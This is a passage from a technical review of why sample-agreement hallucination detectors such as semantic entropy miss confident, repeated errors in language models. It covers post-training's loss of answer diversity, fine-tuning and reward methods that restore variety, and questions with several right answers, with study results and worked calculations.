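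As the models got larger, arbitrary errors became much rarer, while consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 arbitrary and 100 consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The consistent share rises from 25% to 50%. By the table above, the detector's AUROC then falls from 0.79 to 0.68, even though the larger model makes half as many errors and the detector finds arbitrary errors as well as before. The trend also fits the elementary tasks described earlier, where nearly all of the strongest model's failures were repeated ones.

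The low sampling temperature makes consistent errors look more common. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.8 and a single alternative with probability 0.2. All of 15 samples will then give that wrong answer less than 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and all 15 samples give the wrong answer about 40% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as consistent would probably vary at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used.

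Faulty reference answers could also produce part of the trend. When the reference is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time appears to make a consistent error. Larger models know more right answers, so they would be wrongly marked this way more often, even as their real consistent errors declined. Tan and colleagues graded with Llama 3.1 70B, and a manual review of 300 grades found only one disagreement. This suggests the grading was reliable, but the review would not necessarily have caught mistakes in the reference answers.

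### How detectors do on each kind

Tan and colleagues then built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, for four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both sets contained the same number of wrong answers, and each had as many right answers as wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two question sets. The classifiers are small neural networks that predict errors from the model's hidden states.

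| Detector | Arbitrary errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on arbitrary errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. The second result is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree and then tested a detector that relies on disagreement. The z/2 formula therefore predicts roughly what they found.

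Two of the eight scores are above 0.5, which would be impossible if every one of these errors had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. Tan and colleagues used 15 samples to define the errors but ten to compute semantic entropy. If the ten were new samples, they would disagree with each other on some of the errors. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, and ten new samples would then include at least one different answer 40% of the time.

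The drop in the other detectors is more informative, because the definition doesn't require it. For average token probability, the drop is not very surprising, since an answer that a model repeats 15 times is likely to have a high probability. But the classifiers don't use the repeated samples, and their scores still fell by 0.10 to 0.14. This suggests that consistent errors resemble right answers inside the model as well as in its output. The resemblance is incomplete, since even a classifier trained on other questions stayed well above chance, and Tan and colleagues improved on it by adding a second model.

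*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes a test that selected answers by the model's confidence instead of by agreement. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, self-consistency separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model. This selection is also somewhat circular, because an answer with such a high probability will usually recur. But it does show that once low-confidence answers are screened out, further sampling cannot find most of the remaining errors.

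### What a wrong consensus is made of

If samples influenced one another, a better sampling procedure might stop them from agreeing on a wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested a simpler explanation, in which a model has a fixed probability of giving each wrong answer to a question and each sample is drawn independently from those probabilities.

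One analysis used public data in which GPT-4.1 had answered each question 50 times per run, over several runs. For each run, it estimated the probability of each answer from the question's other runs, simulated 50 independent answers and found the most common one. It then compared agreement in the simulated and real runs where the most common answer was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all the agreement on both sets.

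On this account, when a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, it is mostly because the model has a stable preference for that answer to that question, which extra samples cannot correct. The unexplained part for GPT-4.1 may come from differences between runs, since a simulation that let the preferences vary from run to run accounted for more than the whole gap on AIME. Zhang and colleagues caution that their method does not identify where the preferences come from. It would not distinguish a misconception from a falsehood the model was trained to give.

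In the same study, agreement still helped separate right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85. Premise 2 therefore held as a tendency, even though consensus on a wrong answer was common.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer even when it can produce the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found many confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly. They first selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model "knew", meaning only that it answered them correctly in all six attempts, one at temperature 0 and five at temperature 0.5.

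They then put the same questions in slightly different settings. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains spelling mistakes, two students are preparing for a test that one of them only needs to pass. Some answers that had been reliably right became wrong.

Simhi and colleagues measured the certainty of these wrong answers in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain. They used graded answers to set the threshold, so someone without labels could easily do worse. Not all of these errors are strictly consistent, because an answer can count as certain even if its samples disagree a little, but a detector with that threshold would still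 miss them.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the certain errors were noise, cases in which an uncertain model happened to look certain, by comparing those from the two settings. They measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. If each set has 100 questions and they share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or 11%. With semantic entropy as the measure of certainty, the overlap was between 7% and 27%, depending on the model and question set. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 11%, and the certain errors overlapped more in all 12 comparisons.

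The Alice and Bob prompt comes close to encouraging mistakes, so the result might have depended on odd prompts. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using 56 prompts with more natural wording, which human annotators checked for neutral tone. On average, the models were still certain in 9% to 43% of their errors, depending on the model, question set and measure. These high-certainty errors also recurred across the prompts more often than chance predicts.

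Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the plain prompt. When the prompt also asked for truthful and accurate responses, it answered "Arctic fox". Under a similar instruction, Mistral 7B changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

The follow-up also tested whether the models had the right answers available. The researchers computed the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers, and added it to the hidden state while the model was answering a question it had got wrong. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had never got right. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the gap supports distinguishing between them.

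These results also limit what "belief" can mean in premise 1. The sampled answers estimate how the model's probability is spread across answers for one exact prompt. Even when they suggest a firm belief, adding a sentence irrelevant to the facts can shift the probability to a different answer.

### Does rewording expose them?

If changing a prompt can make a model give the same wrong answer every time, changing the prompt might also reveal such an error. A detector could ask the question in several wordings and compare the answers, an extension that Farquhar and colleagues suggested in 2024. This needs no labels, only rewordings that keep the question's meaning.

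Kim, Gal and colleagues ran the largest recent test, reported in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings, with up to 30 paraphrases per question. When a model's original answer was wrong, they checked whether any variant produced the right one.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from the 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both. In the 2024 study, the word means an error that changes when the model answers again. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that persists, meaning that no variant gives the right answer, and they call an error that some variant corrects a "semantic illusion". The table shows how the two sets of terms apply to a wrong answer when the model never expresses doubt.

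| Behaviour of the wrong answer | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between samples, and is sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Changes between samples, but is never right | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Repeats under the original prompt, but some rewording corrects it | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

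For 62% of the errors, at least one of ten paraphrases led the model to the right answer. Another 36% stayed wrong under every paraphrase, and in the remaining 2% the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. The 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that no rewording can correct, because adding paraphrases can only reduce it.

The 62% includes arbitrary errors that came out right on another draw, because the variants included different sampling settings, so it doesn't show how many consistent errors rewording exposes. The other 36% also include some arbitrary errors, since a model that gives ten different wrong answers is never right. Questions that draw varying wrong answers may be common. In the follow-up by Simhi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right in all six attempts on 66% of TriviaQA questions, in none on 31%, and in some on only 3%. On that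 evidence, much of the disagreement on such questions must be between different wrong answers.

The detection results also suggest that most persistent errors are not identical in every sample. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. If most persistent errors were identical, detectors that compare samples should have missed far more of them. This is weak evidence, because some of the detectors use other signals and the seven detectors' results varied widely.

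Even when a rewording can correct an error, most rewordings do not. Among the correctable errors, the median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance of producing the right answer, ten rewordings would include at least one right answer about 75% of the time. A detector could also catch errors that no rewording corrects, because any change in the answer's meaning is enough for it to flag a possible error.

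Inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain had a particularly large effect. When Kim and colleagues added a variant with this instruction, the share of errors that were persistent and always stated with confidence fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the errors that left this group became admissions of uncertainty. The same seven detectors missed half of the errors that remained in it.

The experiments by Simhi and colleagues indicate more directly how a change of prompt can affect errors that look certain. If the sets of certain errors from two prompts are equal in size, an overlap of 7% to 27% means that only 13% to 43% of the errors under one prompt recur as certain errors under the other. In the other cases, the model either answers correctly or becomes less certain, and comparing the results from the two prompts might reveal either change. But the researchers had chosen questions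 that the models could answer, so this is a favourable case. If a misconception is common throughout the training text, every version of the question will probably lead to the same false answer.

Rewording can also disturb right answers. In the follow-up study, changes of prompt turned 4% to 14% of reliably right answers into wrong ones. Suppose that a model gives 900 right answers and 40 consistent errors, and that a rewording exposes half of the errors but changes 5% of the right answers. The detector then flags 20 more errors, along with 45 right answers. That many false alarms may be acceptable in a hospital but not in a search engine, and measuring these rates on a new task requires some graded answers.

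## Training that makes a model's answers alike

How often a model repeats its errors depends partly on its training. A base model spreads its probability over many answers, and post-training concentrates it on fewer. Detectors would improve if this happened only to right answers, because those would agree more while wrong ones still varied, but the usual training methods do not ensure that. The calibration theory behind premise 2 also does not cover models trained on preferences or rewards.

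### How rewards narrow the answers

Preference training starts with pairs of answers, each marked with the one raters preferred. In the standard model, each answer has a score r, and if one answer scores d higher than another, raters prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Training then adjusts the language model to give higher-scoring answers without moving too far from the original model. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its original probabilities, and 0.1 is a common value.

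Small preferences can have large effects under this rule. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia with probability 0.6 and Canberra with probability 0.4, and raters prefer the Sydney answer 57% of the time, perhaps because it sounds friendlier. The score difference is then 0.3. With β at 0.1, the odds of Sydney grow by a factor of e³, about 20, and its probability rises to 0.97. The chance that ten samples all agree rises from less than 1% to 72%. If raters had favoured Canberra by the same margin, its probability would have risen to 0.93, so the samples would also have agreed more. Real training stops well short of these changes but pushes in the same direction.

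Developers also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that this reward is the same whether or not the wrong answers agree. A widely used method samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers in a group are wrong, each gets the average reward and the model learns nothing from that question. The training therefore does not directly discourage an error that the model always repeats.

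Some newer methods reward agreement itself in order to train models on tasks that have no answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes methods that treat the majority answer as correct, and another that rewards each answer according to how many samples share its meaning. If nine of 16 samples give the same wrong answer, both approaches make that answer more likely. The survey warns that training a model to minimise its entropy may cause overconfidence and worse reasoning. Training that rewards agreement is a particular problem for premise 3 because it suits the same ungraded tasks as self-consistency detectors and raises agreement there without checking whether the answers are right.

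### How much variety disappears

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on TruthfulQA. Each version answered every question ten times at temperature 1, in at most 40 tokens. On 200 questions, the single-cluster rate, the share of questions for which all of a model's answers fall into one cluster, was 1.0% for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6. On all 790 questions, the post-trained model's single-cluster rate was 40%.

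These rates come from a crude rule that merges answers if they share enough two-character sequences, so they reflect wording more than meaning. Other rules gave very different results for post-trained models.

| Clustering rule | Qwen3-14B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared two-character sequences | 40% | 1% |
| Embeddings | 79% | 78% |
| Two-way entailment | 6–9% | not reported |

The embedding rule probably merges some answers that differ, and the entailment rule separates answers that agree on the main point but add different details. Liu repeated the embedding test for Mistral with a second embedding model and got 92%, which he presents as independent confirmation. But the correlation between the two embedding models' cluster counts across questions was only 0.03, and it should be higher if both are good measures of the same thing.

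Answer length also affects the rate. In a test on 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens lowered Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%, because longer texts rarely overlap as closely. The base model's rate stayed near zero at every length. Post-training seems to make this model's answers more alike, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it.

Measuring the single-cluster rate requires no labels, so Liu suggests checking it before using a detector and distrusting the detector if the rate exceeds 5%. But a high rate does not prove that anything is wrong, since a model that always answered correctly would have a rate of 100%. The rate is more useful alongside a rough estimate of the model's accuracy. For example, if the samples are unanimous on 90% of questions and the model is wrong on 25%, the samples must be unanimous and wrong on at least 15%.

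Raising the temperature restores only some of the lost variety. With five samples per question, the share of questions on which all of Qwen's answers fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. If a model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.999 and a single alternative with probability 0.001, ten samples all agree 99% of the time at temperature 1 and still about 90% of the time at 1.5. A higher temperature also makes right answers vary more, so it raises the number of false alarms along with the number of errors found.

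### Which stage of training is responsible

Liu attributes the loss mainly to preference training, based on Zephyr, a model whose developers released a version from each training stage. The single-cluster rate was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example responses and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation. On 200 questions, those rates correspond to zero, three and eight questions, so Liu's attribution depends on an increase of five questions at the preference stage. The average number of clusters fell about equally at both stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 and then to 8.0.

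After training with a different recipe, Tulu 3, the rate was only 0.5%, or one question, even though that recipe also included preference training with the same β. Qwen3-14B's separate training stages are not public, so these tests cannot show what caused its much larger loss.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a broader test on 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers release both the models and the training data. They collected 16 answers from each version to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

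| Line of models | Example responses | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of variety came from training on example responses. Two related models wrote all of these responses, so Olmo learned to produce a narrow range of answers. The Instruct line started from the Think model after that first stage and regained some variety from examples with more varied sources, so preference training had more variety to remove. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when variety disappears. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model preserved variety, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics was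 only 50% to 61%, compared with 93% for Think.

The wording often became more varied even as the answers became more alike in meaning, so someone who skimmed a few samples might think the model was still giving different answers. On story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Variety among wrong answers

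Training harms a detector when it makes the remaining wrong answers more alike. It does no harm by removing wrong answers, which improves the model, or by making right answers more uniform, which reduces false alarms. Karouzos and colleagues separated these two harmless effects by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety remained, so most of it came from right answers becoming more alike. On one set of programming tasks, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the loss there came from the model making fewer mistakes. This calculation does not measure whether the remaining wrong answers became more alike.

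Althoubi found that the Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched more often when the models reasoned before answering. The pattern extended to other model families. On MATH-500, wrong answers matched more often in each of the four reasoning models tested than in any of the four models that answered without reasoning.

When Karouzos and colleagues prevented the Think models from reasoning, the answers to grade-school problems became more varied as measured by an entailment model, with the score rising from 0.70 to 0.87. They attribute this to more varied wrong answers, which agrees with what Althoubi found. Their main measure did not show variety returning, but it may miss such changes because it compares whole answers by embedding, and two solutions that differ only in the final number have similar embeddings.

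### A test built from misconceptions

Liu found that semantic entropy was nearly useless for detecting Qwen's errors on TruthfulQA. Its AUROC was 0.55 with the two-character rule, 0.54 with embeddings and between 0.50 and 0.51 with entailment. Liu attributes this to the answers being so alike, since every question whose answers form a single cluster gets the same score.

That cannot explain the entailment result, because the entailment models found a single cluster on at most 9% of questions. If semantic entropy had worked on the other questions as well as it did in the 2024 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the overall AUROC would have been around 0.74. Instead, the differences between samples had little to do with errors. Many were probably paraphrases that the entailment models separated by mistake. The grading may also have lowered the scores, since the small model that judged the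 answers agreed only moderately with the reference answers.

The choice of questions probably matters as much. TruthfulQA's questions are about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned well before post-training. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on the same questions. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, both so close to zero that the scores overlapped heavily.

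Results from Olmo 3 are further evidence that post-training is not the whole cause. Taking a majority vote on TruthfulQA lowered the accuracy of every version that Karouzos and colleagues tested, including the base model. The base model's answers already tended to agree on misconceptions, and post-training can strengthen that tendency.

These results show how self-consistency detectors behave when misconceptions are common, and the failure rate on ordinary questions will probably differ. But models can still give uniform answers to ordinary questions. Liu found that for 58% of 200 questions taken from Google searches, Mistral 7B's sampled answers all fell into one cluster when grouped by embeddings, though Liu had no base model for comparison.

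### GPT-5.4 on seven tasks

Most of these experiments used small open models. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested larger commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their seven tasks range from trivia to reading the amounts on handwritten cheques. For most tasks, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and clustered answers whose embeddings were similar enough.

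The table compares the AUROCs of standard semantic entropy and a graded score that applies the eigenvalue calculation from Kernel Language Entropy to the similarities between embeddings.

| Task | GPT-4.1-mini, standard | GPT-4.1-mini, graded | GPT-5.4, standard | GPT-5.4, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
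| Summaries of financial texts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Questions about a short passage | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The standard score ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4 and was near chance on four of the seven tasks. The scores with GPT-4.1-mini were no better, so these results do not show that detection gets worse as models improve.

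The immediate cause was that when the model was wrong, its sampled answers to a question usually all fell into one cluster, giving an entropy of zero. The share of wrong answers with zero entropy ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Pawar and colleagues do not say which model these shares describe, but the results reported with them match those for GPT-4.1-mini, not GPT-5.4. If 99% of wrong answers have zero entropy, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.505, even if the detector finds every other error. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.504 on the financial summaries.

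However, a single cluster does not necessarily indicate a consistent error, because clustering by embedding can group different answers together. Cheque amounts that differ by one digit have similar embeddings, as do dates that differ only in the year. In one finance question, the correct date was 15 December 2022, but the model answered 15 December 2021. An embedding rule could easily merge the two.

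The graded score shows that this happened often with GPT-5.4. On summaries and cheques, the standard score was at chance, but the graded score reached 0.75 and 0.77 from the same samples. The answers differed in ways that revealed errors, and the clustering discarded those differences. On cheques, two answers went into the same cluster if their similarity was at least 0.85, so a pair with a similarity of 0.95 had a standard entropy of zero but a graded entropy of 0.12.

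Better thresholds might also have helped. The researchers chose one for each task using separate validation data and used it for every model. For GPT-4.1-mini on cheques, a different threshold raised the best cluster-based score to 0.64, but finding it required graded answers.

For GPT-5.4, even the graded score stayed below 0.56 on questions about finance, law or a short passage, so clustering is not the full explanation. Either the wrong answers there were alike, or they differed in details too small for the embeddings to capture.

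The datasets are also small, with 30 to 200 examples each. For GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.72. The 30 questions about long documents gave a standard score of 0.62 for GPT-5.4 but 0.24 for the earlier GPT-5.1, which shows how unstable results from so few questions can be. The gaps on summaries and cheques are too large for small samples to explain. But without a base version of GPT-5.4 to test, nobody can say how much of the agreement comes from post-training.

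### Training models to disagree again

Further training might make a model's wrong answers vary. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) first observed that Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. They then used a two-step process to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to vary their answers.

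In the first step, the model learned from several paraphrases of each correct answer instead of a single wording. The second step used preference training, in which the preferred response was a list of differently worded answers and the rejected response was a list of near-identical ones. Neither step marked which questions the model was unsure about. The researchers expected the model to vary only its wording when it knew the answer, and to give different answers when it didn't.

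Averaged over the three models and three question sets, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary training on a single correct answer per question raised it to 0.74, so about half the gain did not come from variety. With the alarm threshold set to accept 80% of right answers, the first step alone cut the share of missed errors from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google searches and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

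The two steps together also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy on the other two sets changed little. Extra errors can raise the AUROC if they are easy to detect, so some of the TriviaQA gain may not be useful. To avoid the loss of accuracy, Li, Dai and Li suggest answering with the original model and using the fine-tuned copy only to detect errors. They report that a fine-tuned model's entropy also predicts the original model's errors.

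Yu and colleagues instead added a second term to the usual reward for being correct. For a right answer, this term is the share of the other samples that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, it is the share that disagree.

| Answer | Samples | Usual reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Sydney | 4 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average new reward is 0.89, so training makes Canberra more likely and Sydney less likely, as intended. It also makes Melbourne more likely, because a wrong answer that no other sample shares gets an above-average reward. This is why the usual reward has to stay. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the second term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, fell to about 3%.

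Three models were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested on HotpotQA and three question sets not used in training. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, and its lower half shows the average over the three new sets.

| Model and test questions | Before | Usual reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
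| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new sets | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, new sets | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, new sets | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The new reward improved detection by 0.05 to 0.08 on the new sets, and average accuracy was at most two points lower than with the usual reward. The usual reward hardly changed the AUROC on new questions (middle column), so training on correctness does not always damage a detector. However, these models had already been through post-training, and a short additional run may do less harm than a developer's full programme.

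The way Yu and colleagues graded questions inflates all these AUROCs. They sampled 16 answers and counted a question as correct only if at least half were right. If no meaning accounts for half the samples, the question counts as wrong almost by definition. A question with seven right answers and nine different wrong ones would have high entropy and count as wrong, even though a majority vote would return the right answer.

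Both repairs need labels during training. Li, Dai and Li use reference answers to write the paraphrases, and Yu and colleagues use them to decide which samples to reward for agreeing. After training, neither method needs labels from the new task. The gains on the three new sets suggest that training on one collection of short factual questions also helps on others. Contracts or computer programs would be a much harder test. Only someone who can retrain the model can use either repair, which rules out most customers of commercial chatbots.

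The new reward also has little effect on wrong answers that the model gives almost every time. If all eight samples give the same wrong answer, each gets zero for correctness and zero for disagreement, and the model again learns nothing from that question. This happens 43% of the time if the wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, and 92% of the time if it has a probability of 0.99. The training can still reduce wrong answers that the model gives usually but less consistently.

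## Questions with several right answers, and answers with many claims

Even if training made every wrong answer vary, disagreement would not always indicate an error. Semantic entropy assumes that a question has one right answer and that an answer makes one claim. Many ordinary requests break one of these assumptions, and a request for a biography breaks both.

### Disagreement without error

Suppose someone asks a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and five samples name the Royalists and five the Parliamentarians. All ten answers are right, but the semantic entropy is 0.69, the same as if the model had split evenly between the right target of a drug and a wrong one.

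An ambiguous question can produce the same split. The largest city in Georgia is Atlanta if the question means the American state and Tbilisi if it means the country. A model that knows both facts may give each answer half the time. For the Civil War request, either answer is acceptable, but here the model should ask which Georgia the user means.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared these situations using matched questions. They took questions with several right answers, including the one about the Civil War, and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. One version has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. People checked and corrected the questions, leaving 539 sets of three.

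The three post-trained models tested, which had 8 to 14 billion parameters, correctly answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions and 71% to 77% of those that accepted several answers. When a question was vague, they rarely generated a clarifying question and usually answered one interpretation with apparent confidence.

Ambiguity can therefore make a detector fail in two ways. If the samples switch between readings, the detector flags the question even when the model can answer correctly under each reading. If the samples all follow one reading, the entropy is zero, although the user may have meant the other reading.

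Goloburda and colleagues found that detectors' scores tracked correctness best on questions with a single right answer. When several answers were right, scores based on token probabilities could beat those that compare samples. But comparing samples often worked best on a mixture of single-answer, multiple-answer and vague questions. The grading may explain this. A response to a vague question counted as right only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer, so nearly all responses to the vague questions, a third of the mixture, were graded wrong. A detector could therefore do well by giving vague questions higher scores than the rest.

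### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that exists because a question has several right answers, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has failed to learn. More training data could reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues did not separate the two in their 2024 study.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the distinction precise. They assume that each question has a reference distribution p\*, which gives the probability that each right answer should have. If p is the model's own distribution over meanings, then

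total uncertainty = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the reference distribution, so it depends only on the question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the sum of p\* ln(p\*/p) over the answers. It measures how far the model is from the reference and is zero when the two match. A detector should estimate the KL term, but semantic entropy is H(p), which is neither term.

When a question has one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the KL term is −ln of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Entropy is then a useful guide. With two possible answers, for example, an entropy of 0.5 means that the model gives the right one a probability of at most 0.80.

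Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is on average. Suppose the average of −ln p(right answer) is 0.5, and the entropy is below 0.20 on 60% of questions. A theorem by Tomov and colleagues implies that the model favours the right answer on at least 72% of those low-entropy questions. Up to 28% could still be confident errors.

Both guarantees fail when several answers are right. One test question asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, and its reference distribution gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. The table compares three imaginary models. Model C sometimes wrongly answers Olaf, who is a snowman.

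| Model's answers | Semantic entropy | KL from the reference | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.63 | 0 | 0% |
| B: Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0% |
| C: Elsa 67%, Anna 1%, Olaf 32% | 0.68 | 1.15 | 32% |

Models A and C have nearly the same entropy, but A is never wrong and C is wrong about a third of the time. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the model's probabilities can reliably tell such cases apart, because any set of probabilities perfectly matches one possible reference distribution and badly misses another. The proof does not cover a detector that also uses the text of the answers, which could check whether Elsa and Anna can both be right.

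Clarifying an ambiguous question can show, without labels, how much of the uncertainty comes from the question and how much from the model. In the Georgia example, the answers to the original question have an entropy of 0.69. If the model always answers Atlanta when the question specifies the state and Tbilisi when it specifies the country, the average entropy after clarification is zero, so all the uncertainty came from the question. If the answers to each clarified question are still evenly split, the uncertainty came from the model. Clarification does not help with the Civil War request, which is already clear.

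### Testing detectors when several answers are right

To test detectors on such questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated reference distributions by counting how often each right answer appears in English Wikipedia alongside the question's main words. They used an entailment model to check that the text states the fact. This gave them 468 questions based on MAQA, whose questions have several right answers, and 2,553 based on AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous.

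They also tested iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed in 2024 to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The method adds a possible answer to the prompt and repeats the question. If the prompt gives Anna as one answer, a model that has learned both princesses' names should still produce each name at about the same rate as before, while a model that hasn't is more likely to copy whichever name it was shown. A large change in the model's probabilities therefore suggests that it has not learned the answers.

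The table gives ranges over three base and three post-trained models, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The measure, which works like AUROC, is the chance that the detector gives the higher score to whichever of two questions has the larger KL term. The classifier is a small neural network that predicts the KL term from the model's hidden states.

| Detector | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
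|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Trained classifier | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Semantic entropy fell almost to chance on the MAQA questions, and iterative prompting did no better. Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption behind iterative prompting unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt conflicts with what they have learned. If a model often copies a suggested answer even when it has learned the correct one, the method will misclassify the model's own answer as a guess.

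On the questions whose right answers were most evenly spread, many detectors ranked the models' uncertainty backwards. A model that matches the reference on such a question has high entropy, so low entropy is a sign of a mismatch.

However, these results are weaker evidence about error detection than they appear. Model B in the *Frozen* example has a large KL term because it hardly ever names Anna, but its answers are never wrong, which is enough for someone who wants the name of one princess. The frequency of each answer in Wikipedia is also a questionable standard for how often a model should give it.

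*MAQA* (2024), which introduced the first set of questions, graded answers as right or wrong and also found that error detection got worse when a question had several right answers. The AUROC fell more on its own questions than on the ambiguous ones in AmbigQA, possibly because most ambiguous questions still call for a single answer, the study suggests. The models had to list all the right answers, which is harder than naming one, so the drop may not be the same size for requests like the one about the Civil War.

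### When one answer implies another

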